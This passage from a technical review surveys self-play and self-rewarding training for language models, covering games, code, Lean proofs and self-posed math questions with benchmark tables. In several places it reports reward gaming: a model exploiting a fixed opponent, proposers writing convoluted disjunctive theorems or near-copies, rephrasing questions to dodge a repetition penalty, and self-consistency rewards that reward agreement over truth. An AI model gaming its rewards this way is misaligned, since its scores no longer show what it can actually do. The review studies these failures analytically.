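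Self-play failed in a strictly competitive version, in which each player's reward was its own points minus the other's. The model got better at reaching deals with itself but did no better against GPT-4. The theoretical guarantee covers only this version, because only this version is zero-sum, but the guarantee is very weak here. A player who always claims every object gets either everything or no deal, which is worth zero. Two players using this safe strategy never agree and have no reason to talk.

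### Three small games and eight reasoning tests

*SPIRAL* tests whether playing games can teach a language model anything useful elsewhere. Its three games are tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a poker game with three cards) and Simple Negotiation, in which players with different private values trade resources. One model plays both sides and writes out its reasoning before each move. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Training then raises the probability of the text the model wrote as the winner, including its reasoning, and lowers the probability of the text it wrote as the loser.

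Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so the two sides don't have equal chances. The method keeps a running average of each side's results in each game and subtracts it from the reward. If the first player averages 0.4, a win counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

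The researchers tested five models on eight benchmarks, covering mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. They compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 winning games. The "expert" in those games was a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, playing against itself. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Before training | Imitation of expert games | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
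| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model, though for Llama, imitation did better on two of the eight benchmarks. None of the training games contained a benchmark problem. This is good evidence that practice in a closed game can improve performance outside it.

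Self-play also did better than training against fixed opponents. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that made random moves. When it trained against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, it went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its scores on reasoning benchmarks rose less than with self-play. The researchers argue that it had found a way to exploit Gemini and stopped learning. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the self-play model kept learning than its win rate against its recent versions, which the researchers also cite. That rate stayed at 50–52%, but a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against itself.

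### New skills or old ones?

The gains vary widely by model. The three base models, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8 and 10.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had been trained to follow instructions, gained 2 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason step by step, gained 1.4. Self-play therefore helps models outside the Qwen family too, but it seems to help most when a model has abilities it doesn't yet use reliably.

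The game results support the same conclusion. Against the stronger Gemini-2.0-Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of tic-tac-toe games, while random moves won 24.5%. The model was probably failing to give its moves in the right format. Across six games, three of them new, self-play raised its average win rate from 18.7% to 59.5%, close to the 57.6% of an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

*SPIRAL* argues that the games taught reasoning habits that carry over. When GPT-4.1 labeled the model's reasoning from late in training, it found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, and expected-value calculations in 78% and 28%, respectively. The model therefore used some of the same methods in both, but it may not have learned them from the games, since it had presumably read many worked solutions beforehand.

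### Rewards that carry no information

A more troubling possibility is that almost any reward would have helped. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems but assigned the rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500, a standard benchmark, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and the gains largely vanished on the AIME 2025 competition.

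How can random rewards help? There are three competing explanations:

- The training method caps how much each update can change the model, and this cap may favour habits that were already common. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems in the style of computer code, which works well.
- The model may have memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
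- A strong model may gain from random rewards for other reasons, since the effect of the cap seems too small and some non-Qwen models improve too.

The starting score can also be misleading. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models did much worse when prompted in the official chat format, so some of the apparent gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave a partly trained OLMo-2 model an instruction to solve a maths problem, but replaced the problem with random pieces of text and assigned rewards by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn, so the model must already have had the ability.

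These experiments don't refute *SPIRAL*, which used different models. Its Qwen3-4B-Base model also improved on AIME 2025, from 6.2 to 13.3. Training against random moves failed, which suggests that not every game reward produces gains, but that test changed the opponent as well as the reward. The paper doesn't report a better control, which would keep the self-play games and decide the winner by coin toss. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain depended on winning.

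### Replications in 2026

*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got much weaker results. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 50% to 45% after self-play, whereas the original paper had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%.

That failure is inconclusive. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so five percentage points is two questions if the model answered each once. The original researchers averaged scores over 32 attempts. The new runs also seem to have been much smaller, at about 30 GPU-hours instead of 200. Feng and colleagues then had GPT-4 grade how general the model's reasoning was, and gave more weight to games with general reasoning. This raised the AMC-23 score to 60%, but the model was no longer learning from the games' results alone.

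Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more informative comparison in *GameSmith*. They had one language model write 26 new games and a second model program each one independently from the same description. They rejected any game for which the two programs gave different results. With the original three, this gave 29 families of games. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate Qwen3-32B's play, then trained it by self-play and tested it on 13 benchmarks.

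| Training | Average score |
|---|---:|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation on the three original games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on other reasoning problems, without games | 60.8 |
| Imitation on all 29 families | 62.5 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Imitation accounts for 17 of the 19.4 points gained, and self-play for the other 2.4. Self-play might have gained more if it had come first. But imitating the same teacher on problems without games worked as well as imitating it on the three original games. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from copying a stronger model's way of reasoning, which that model can demonstrate on many kinds of problems.

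Using more families of games still improved transfer, as varying the goals seems to have done in XLand, and self-play added a little more. On balance, the evidence suggests that these games mainly teach a model to use abilities it acquired from text. Some researchers have since moved from fixed games to models that write their own problems. Several of the original team did so in *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

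### Self-play that is really imitation

Some methods called self-play have no game score. The best known is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. It needs prompts with reference answers, which the researchers describe as human-annotated. In each round, the current model writes an answer to every prompt. A new version then learns to favour the reference answers over the current model's answers, and it replaces the current model in the next round.

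For a prompt with reference answer y and model answer y′, training minimises

log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = β × [log(π(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π(y′) / π_old(y′))]

Here π(y) is the probability the new model gives to an answer y, π_old(y) is the probability the old model gives to it, and β is a constant. At the start of a round the two models are identical, so z is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If β is 1 and the new model makes the reference answer twice as likely and the old model's answer half as likely, the loss falls to about 0.22.

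Chen and colleagues applied SPIN to a model that had already been trained to copy example answers. The model's average score on a group of standard benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while further training to copy the answers brought no improvement or lowered the score. SPIN can therefore improve a model further with the same examples.

But the examples also set its limit. The researchers prove that training reaches its optimum only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the reference answers. The two sets are then indistinguishable, so the model has nothing left to learn. AlphaGo Zero had no such limit because its reward came from winning under the rules of Go, regardless of how people played.

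*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison exact. In adversarial imitation learning, one player learns to tell an expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner tries to become indistinguishable from the expert. SPIN does this with one language model in both roles. The paper shows that the usual version of SPIN amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the model and the expert, the same quantity used in the KL penalty. It also points out that SPIN trains the model to prefer the reference answer even when the model's own answer is as good or better.

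## Code and formal proof: models that set their own exercises

SPIN can't take a model beyond its reference answers. Programming and formal mathematics don't need such answers, since a checker program can decide whether a solution is right. A Python interpreter can run code, and a proof checker can test every step of a proof. But a model also needs a steady supply of exercises at the right level. In Go, the program gets a suitably hard opponent by playing a copy of itself. A programming exercise has no opponent, so several teams have trained models to write their own exercises.

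### One model in two roles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, gave a single language model two roles. As the proposer it writes a task, and as the solver it attempts the task. Every task is built around a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The solver may face three types of task:

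- In deduction, it sees the program and the input 3, and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output 7, and looks for an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct.
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes the program. Python tests its answer on pairs it hasn't seen.

The proposer writes only the program and the input, and Python runs the program to get the correct answer. This makes the training signal grounded, meaning that it depends on something the model doesn't control, in this case what Python returns for a given program and input.

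Each proposed task must also pass a filter before entering training. Its program has to run without an error, avoid software packages listed as risky, and give the same output when run twice.

The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses half a point for a wrong one and loses a full point for one in the wrong format. The reward for a valid task depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

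proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

The proposer earns 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, and 0.875 if it succeeds in only one. The reward is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

### What "zero data" leaves out

The table compares this method with three others that used human-curated problems. All the models are Qwen2.5 models with about seven billion parameters, though they didn't all start from the same version.

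| Model | Curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder before training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| The same after Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| CodeR1, trained on coding | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |
| ORZ, trained on mathematics | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| PRIME-Zero, trained on mathematics and coding | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

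Absolute Zero had the best average score, and training on its Python exercises raised its mathematics score by 15 points, which is substantial transfer to new tasks. However, ORZ and PRIME-Zero, which trained on human-curated problems that included mathematics, did better in that subject.

"Zero data" describes only this stage of training. The model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, presumably including many worked exercises. Zhao and colleagues then gave it one example program, which returned its input, and they say the model could have started without it. AlphaGo Zero could start from random parameters because random moves still produce a finished game with a winner. A language model with random parameters would almost never write a working program, so it would have almost nothing to learn from.

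The gains also depended on the starting model. The coding models gained 5.7 points at 3B parameters, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method using human-curated mathematics problems. Some Qwen models improve even with random rewards, so part of the gain may come from using existing abilities more reliably.

*CompassPlay* (2026) reran Absolute Zero on the 7B coding model and added a control in which only the solver earned rewards. The proposer still wrote the tasks, and its behaviour still changed because both roles shared one network.

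| Version | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Only the solver earns rewards | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Both roles earn rewards | 56.9 | 47.7 |

The solver-only version ran just once, so small differences mean little. But most of the improvement evidently came from practising on checked tasks, and rewarding the proposer for difficulty added little or nothing.

### Training with and without a gate

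Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested how much such a system depends on its gate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. They varied three parts of the system:

- The solver's reward was either truthful or based on self-consistency. The truthful reward compared each answer with Python's output. The self-consistency reward was the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed with the one in question, whether or not it was right.
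- The proposer always earned more when the solver failed more often. To measure failure, the researchers compared the solver's answers either with Python's output or with the output that the proposer itself had claimed.
- The gate either admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, or it was off and admitted anything in a readable format.

They repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations on whole numbers, in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

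| Gate | Solver's reward | Reference for the proposer | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | Truthful | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Self-consistency | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Self-consistency | Proposer's claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truthful | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Truthful | Proposer's claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
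| Off | Self-consistency | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Self-consistency | Proposer's claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all three reward combinations worked with the gate on. All four failed with it off, even when the solver's reward was truthful.

The self-consistency runs collapsed because they rewarded agreement instead of accuracy. Suppose nine of the 16 answers are 7 and the other seven are 8. Each 7 earns 9/16 and each 8 earns 7/16, so training makes 7 more likely even if the right answer is 8. Eventually all 16 answers agree and earn the same maximum reward, so the reward no longer gives training a signal for changing the model. In the runs without a gate, the model reached this point in about 200 steps, with an average reward close to 1 and an accuracy close to 0.

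The truthful reward failed for a different reason. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output wasn't fixed. For example, Python may print a set of words in a different order each time it runs. Even a solver that understands the program perfectly can't know which order was recorded as the answer. As such programs filled the training pool, the reward stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

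The toy language separates the two causes. Its outputs are never ambiguous, so the runs with a truthful reward stayed near their starting accuracy even without a gate. The self-consistency runs still got worse. The rules of Go similarly guarantee a definite result for every finished game, so AlphaZero didn't need a separate gate. (The toy results are better evidence of collapse than of learning. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and the best run gained only 0.10.)

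So the self-consistency reward worked only with the Python gate, which ensured that each program had a right answer without showing it to the solver. On such programs, the most common answer is probably correct often enough for agreement to be a useful reward.

### A better-informed proposer and a leaking gate

When the solver's reward was self-consistency and the gate was off, the Python run collapsed faster if the proposer's reward used true outputs, which seems paradoxical. Pu and colleagues explain that this proposer wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, so the solver's answers converged more quickly, but nothing in the solver's reward made them converge on the truth. The pattern isn't clear in the toy language, where the run whose proposer's reward used true outputs finished at 0.38 and the other at 0.18.

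The researchers then let a fixed share of the failed programs through the gate, using self-consistency for the solver and the proposer's own claims as its reference. Accuracy on the Python task was 0.674 when no failed programs got through, 0.668 when 5% did, 0.651 when 20% did, and 0.004 when 40% did. The collapse at 40% was not visible in an average over several tests, which was 0.329 at that point, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

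The problem showed up earlier in the training data. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely moved. In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy fell to 0.481 by step 500, compared with 0.686 without the leak. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the start, but this may reflect variation between runs.

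With a strict gate, the model also stopped improving eventually. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool, and the solver had exhausted the older ones. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the requirement that tasks be neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. They suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

A task can have a definite answer and suitable difficulty and still be useless. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that a proposer's questions lost their variety early in training, at about the time the solver's progress levelled off. Standard measures of diversity didn't detect the loss. The researchers suspect it stems from a difference between games and language. AlphaZero's training adds random noise scaled to the number of legal moves, but there is no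 comparable list of legal questions.

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied the problem over much longer training runs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. They collected 3,323 theorems, mostly adapted from human mathematics problems from school to university level, and aimed to prove as many as possible.

Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs, served as proposer, solver and guide. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one. The solver made eight attempts at every theorem, old or new, and Lean checked them. The guide, whose weights stayed fixed during training, scored each new theorem for its relevance to the unproved theorem and the clarity of its wording.

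The proposer's reward was

difficulty score × guide score

The difficulty score was again 1 − s, but it was zero if no attempt succeeded or the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide gave 0 to 5 points for relevance, up to 2 for a simple conclusion, and 1 for having no unnecessary assumptions. If it rated the conclusion highly complex, its whole score was zero.

If the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, the difficulty score is 0.75. If the guide gives the theorem 6 points, the product of the two scores is 4.5. A convoluted theorem that the solver proves only once in eight attempts has a higher difficulty score, 0.875, but its product is zero if the guide gives it zero points.

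Without the guide, the proposer learned to write needlessly complicated theorems. More than 80% of them ended in alternatives joined by "or", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems, and their conclusions became almost ten times as long. Proving a statement of the form "A or B or C" requires proving only one part, but the solver has to find one it can prove. This probably made the theorems difficult without requiring any new mathematical idea. The solver could prove more of these theorems than of the guided proposer's, which gave it more to train on, but it made less progress on the target theorems.

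The *CompassPlay* experiments revealed another shortcut in Lean. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a new one. It received a higher reward if learning to prove the new theorem would push the network's parameters in a similar direction to learning to prove the original. Copying the original was the easiest way to do this. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying.

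### How much the guide achieved

Bailey and colleagues compared their guided method with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same targets. To estimate where each would level off, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved at least once. The fitted ceiling was 7% higher for the guided method. After eight million generated outputs, the guided method had also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning hadn't proved after four million.

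The guide accounted for a small part of the advantage. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. When they also removed the target theorems from the proposer's prompt, the proposer still wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver proved no more targets than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Showing the proposer the target theorems seems to have mattered more than having the guide judge the style of its exercises.

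After 200 rounds, the 7B model had proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost 100 times as large. But the comparison measures persistence more than general ability. The larger model had four attempts at each theorem, or about 13,000 in total. The smaller model had trained on these theorems, and its count included every target it had proved at any time during 6.3 million outputs. The experiment didn't test whether the smaller model had become better at proving theorems outside the list.

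People also contributed more than the term "self-guidance" suggests. The targets came from human mathematics. After a long trial, the researchers read the proposer's theorems, identified their faults and revised the guide's instructions by hand so that it would mark such theorems down. The guide's scores then reflected, in effect, a human judgement about what makes a good exercise.

The solver also had to keep varying its answers somewhat. With a different training method, it soon gave nearly the same answer every time, so it proved a given theorem either every time or never. Most proposals then got a difficulty score of zero, which left the proposer almost nothing to learn from. The final result was no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

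### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the system in formal mathematics most similar to AlphaZero. It uses a neural network and a search to choose each step of a proof in Lean, and it learns from the proofs that Lean accepts. Because Lean has fixed rules and checks proofs exactly, proving a stated theorem is much like playing a closed game without an opponent.

When AlphaProof faces a hard problem, it can continue training on related problems. According to Bailey and colleagues, a fixed version of Google's Gemini model writes these problems. This isn't self-play by a strict definition, because Gemini is neither a copy of the prover nor an earlier version of it. But like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines search and learning with an exact result.

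Bailey and colleagues also tested a fixed proposer, using their own 7B model. It did better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than proposers that kept learning, with or without the guide. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the fixed proposer wrote and ran out of useful practice. A much larger model such as Gemini might provide useful practice for longer, so this result doesn't show that AlphaProof would benefit from a proposer that learns.

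### When could a prover keep improving?

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, give conditions under which the number of theorems a model can prove would grow exponentially. They represent all theorems as points in an infinite network and link two theorems if any given prover would have a similar chance of proving each.

The process starts with theorems that have known proofs. In each round, the prover trains on the current set until it can reliably prove nearly every theorem in it. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a linked one at random. Because linked theorems are similar in difficulty, the prover has a reasonable chance of proving the new one. The theorems whose proofs the checker accepts form the next training set.

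Growth depends on how well connected the network is. Let κ be a number such that, for any finite set of theorems, at least 1/κ of the links from its members lead outside the set. Let ε be the share of its training theorems that the prover fails to learn in each round. If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the guaranteed minimum number of provable theorems is multiplied in each round by

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

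If at least half the links always lead outside, κ is 2. With ε at 5%, the minimum grows by about 18% a round. A single long chain of theorems doesn't meet the condition, because only two links lead out of the stretch the prover has learned, however long it is.

The theorem shows that the loop can work without a clever proposer if the checker is reliable and new theorems are always within reach. It doesn't show that real mathematics has this structure, or that a real model can find suitable neighbouring theorems.

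Even exponential growth could consist of ever longer sums. Chen and Li therefore propose counting the theorems within a few links of those the prover already knows. If two provers each know six theorems, the one whose theorems come from two separate areas can reach many more new results than the one whose theorems all come from a single area. Chen and Li also describe a proposer designed to spread its theorems across areas. It addresses the same fault that Bailey and colleagues corrected with their guide, but Chen and Li offer only a proof and no experiment with a trained language model.

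### Transfer to outside benchmarks

In *SPADE*, Liu and colleagues extended self-written exercises from single questions to small interactive worlds. One model writes a game as a Python program that presents a situation, responds to each action and awards points. The same model then plays the game. As the designer, it also writes a hint for each game and receives a larger reward if the hint helps the player. In one game, the hint raised the player's average score from 0.30 to 0.65. A large increase indicates that the game is solvable but that the player hasn't mastered it yet. The designer is also rewarded for games that the player wins about half the time.

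The researchers tested a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on eight benchmarks that it hadn't trained on. Its average score rose from 50.2 to 58.3, compared with 53.0 after training on a fixed collection of hand-built environments. Most of the gain came from four sets of generated reasoning puzzles, where scores rose by an average of 13 points. Science scores rose by 5.4 points and programming by 4.1, but competition mathematics rose by only about 1. A separate version practised with simulated software tools and also gained most on the benchmark closest to its training. As in XLand, training improved performance on new tasks, but the improvement was smaller when the tasks were less like those in training.

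This system also depended on human writing. Each time it designed a game, the model received a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents on mathematics and science. Without these passages, the average benchmark score reached only 53.5, and late in training the model produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Python could run each game, but the model had written the scoring rules itself, so a game that ran properly could still reward the wrong thing.

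*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) relied even less on an outside checker. It trained a proposer and a solver to use software tools, such as a flight-booking service. The proposer wrote a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct command. The command was never run. Automatic checks confirmed only that it had the right format, used a listed tool, filled in the required fields and took its values from the request.

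On five tool-use benchmarks, this training raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 24.9% to 47.3%. (The paper gives 47.8%, which doesn't match its five scores.) The same model averaged 43.6% to 46.1% after training on curated collections of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. But a model with three billion parameters gained less than five points, and the smaller models stopped improving after about three rounds. Much of the benefit may have come from teaching weak models to produce commands in the right form.

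The proposer and solver needed separate networks here. When they shared one, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 30.4%. *Absolute Zero* and *SPADE* both worked with a shared network, so separate networks aren't always necessary.

To catch wrong answer keys, Acikgoz and colleagues kept only the tasks on which the solver's answers consistently matched the proposer's command. This removes many occasional errors. But both networks started as copies of the same model, and if they misinterpret a request in the same way, they will produce the same wrong command and the task will stay in the training set.

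## Tasks without an automatic checker: models that grade themselves

Python can run a program and Lean can check a proof, but neither can measure whether an essay is persuasive. Even a math question has no automatic check if a model made it up and nobody knows the answer. Researchers have tried three substitutes for a checker. The simplest is a majority vote, in which the model answers a question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. The second is a language model that acts as a judge, grading an answer or picking the better of two. Researchers call a model self-rewarding if it judges its own answers during training. The third is a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply.

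### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the right answer four times and six different wrong answers. If training rewards the most common answer, it rewards the right one, and accuracy on that question can rise from 40% to 100%.

The second question asks for the original price of a coat that costs $100 after a 20% discount. Four answers are $125, which is right. The other six are $120, the result of adding 20% to $100. Because $120 wins the vote, training rewards the mistake and accuracy falls from 40% towards zero.

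The vote works only if wrong answers scatter rather than coincide. If 70 of 100 questions are like the first and 30 are like the second, thorough training on the votes raises average accuracy from 40% to 70%. But on each of the other 30, the model now gives the same wrong answer every time, so another round of voting can't correct it. If the proportions are reversed, average accuracy falls to 30%.

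### The gap between answering and checking

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a general measure. Let J(f) be the average true score of the answers from a model f. Now let a model g check those answers, and keep only the ones it approves. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after g's filtering) − J(f)

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If the vote is the filter in the earlier example, the gap is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 on the first question and 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 on the coat question. A new model that learns to reproduce the filtered answers with a loss of at most ε in score improves by at least the gap minus ε. When the gap is zero, the filtered answers are no better than the unfiltered ones, so learning from them brings no improvement.

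The researchers measured the gap in models released in 2023 and 2024 by sampling 128 answers to each question and having a model judge each one. On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for all four Qwen-2 models they report, even though the largest answered 41% correctly. Checking a trivia answer requires knowing the same fact as giving it, so a model that doesn't know the fact can't do either.

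A task can be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is easier than filling one in, but on four-by-four puzzles, filtering gave the three smaller Qwen-2 models almost no improvement. It helped only the 72-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%.

Song and colleagues also repeated the process on school mathematics problems. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models became more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, probably because filtering had removed some rare correct answers. Part of the first round's improvement was only formatting, since the smaller models had learned to put their answers where the test required them.

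### R-Zero's rise and fall

In *Mind the Gap*, the questions came from existing collections. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had the model write the questions too. They made two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and trained them in turn. The solver answers each new question ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

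1 − 2 × |p − ½| − a penalty for repetition

but never less than zero. Leaving out the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree and only 0.2 if nine do. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those for which three to seven answers agreed. It earns 1 for matching the majority answer and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours questions that leave the solver unsure, which may be hard but may also be ambiguous or unanswerable. It also steers training towards questions on which the majority is small and therefore less trustworthy.

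Three rounds of the method raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base by about 6.5 points on seven mathematics benchmarks. Scores on general reasoning tests also rose, by 4.8 points according to the paper's table and 7.5 according to its abstract. Further rounds made the models worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, and the 4B model peaked after three.

In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) followed R-Zero for five rounds and compared it with their own version, which does more to keep the questions varied. The table gives average mathematics scores.

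| Model and method | Before training | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse | 42.6 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Diverse | 49.2 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

By round five, the 4B model had lost nearly all its gains from R-Zero. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued for ten rounds, and the model ended 11.6 points below its starting score.

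The size of the early gain is less certain than the decline. *Questioning the Questions* measured the untrained 4B model at 46.2 instead of 42.6, which reduces R-Zero's best gain from 6.5 points to 2.9. Much of the difference comes from one benchmark, Minerva, where the model scored 51.8 instead of 38.2. Qwen's base models can score much worse with an unsuitable prompt, so the first rounds may partly have taught the model to answer in the expected format. R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero also shrank in this comparison, with only 0.7 points between their best rounds.

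### Different wording, same problem

R-Zero penalizes repetition, but only by comparing the wording of questions within one batch. A proposer can avoid the penalty by rephrasing a question or by returning to an old one in a later round. *R-Diverse* gives examples of three generated questions that asked, in slightly different words, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. Other questions, which could all be solved by the same method, asked for the smallest number n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 were divisible by 3, 4 and 5, or by 5, 7 and 11.

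When GPT-4o compared R-Zero's new questions with similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. It was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core technique, and to favor that judgment when in doubt. The percentages are therefore probably too high, but the increase is still informative, especially because R-Zero's own repetition penalty was falling.

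*Questioning the Questions* found the same fault by a different method. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical structure, and the three most common types made up 59.5% of them. R-Zero, which groups questions by wording, had split the most common type into 22 groups. The penalty depends on group size, so splitting a type this way greatly reduces the penalty for repeating it.

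To detect such repeats, R-Diverse translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, replaces names such as "apples" with letters, and compares the programs. It also stores questions from earlier rounds, penalises new ones that resemble them, and mixes some of the old ones into the solver's training. The 4B model's final score fell from 52.6 to 49.6 without the penalty and the mixing, and to 50.5 without the comparison of programs.

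Many of R-Zero's questions were also invalid, meaning that they didn't make sense or lacked the information needed to answer them. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Huang and colleagues had expected their filter to remove bad questions, but only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions it kept were valid. The filter discards questions on which nearly all the answers agree, and these are often valid questions that are easy for the solver.

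To test whether invalid questions did harm, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired those 507. The first model averaged 46.5 in mathematics and the second 49.9. The gate experiments in Python had a similar problem with programs that had no fixed output.

The researchers' remedy, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. R-Quest also rejects a question if an untrained copy of the model classifies it as the same type as any of eight others from the batch. A question has about a 43% chance of passing this second check if 10% of the batch is of its type, and about a 6% chance if 30% is. With both changes, the 4B model reached its best mathematics score in the tenth round, 5.75 points above its starting score. But GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver to recognise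 invalid questions, so R-Quest's success depends on a stronger model's judgement.

### How soon do the gains stop?

Models don't always decline after three rounds, but their gains often flatten at about that point. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* reports on two models that repeatedly trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics benchmarks, and the 7B version from 45.3 to 50.6. Later rounds improved the models little or made them worse, which the paper attributes to accumulated errors in the labels. The paper used the method from *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which had found that the accuracy of these labels rose over three rounds. Both findings could be true, since labels can become more accurate on average while the remaining errors become harder to remove.

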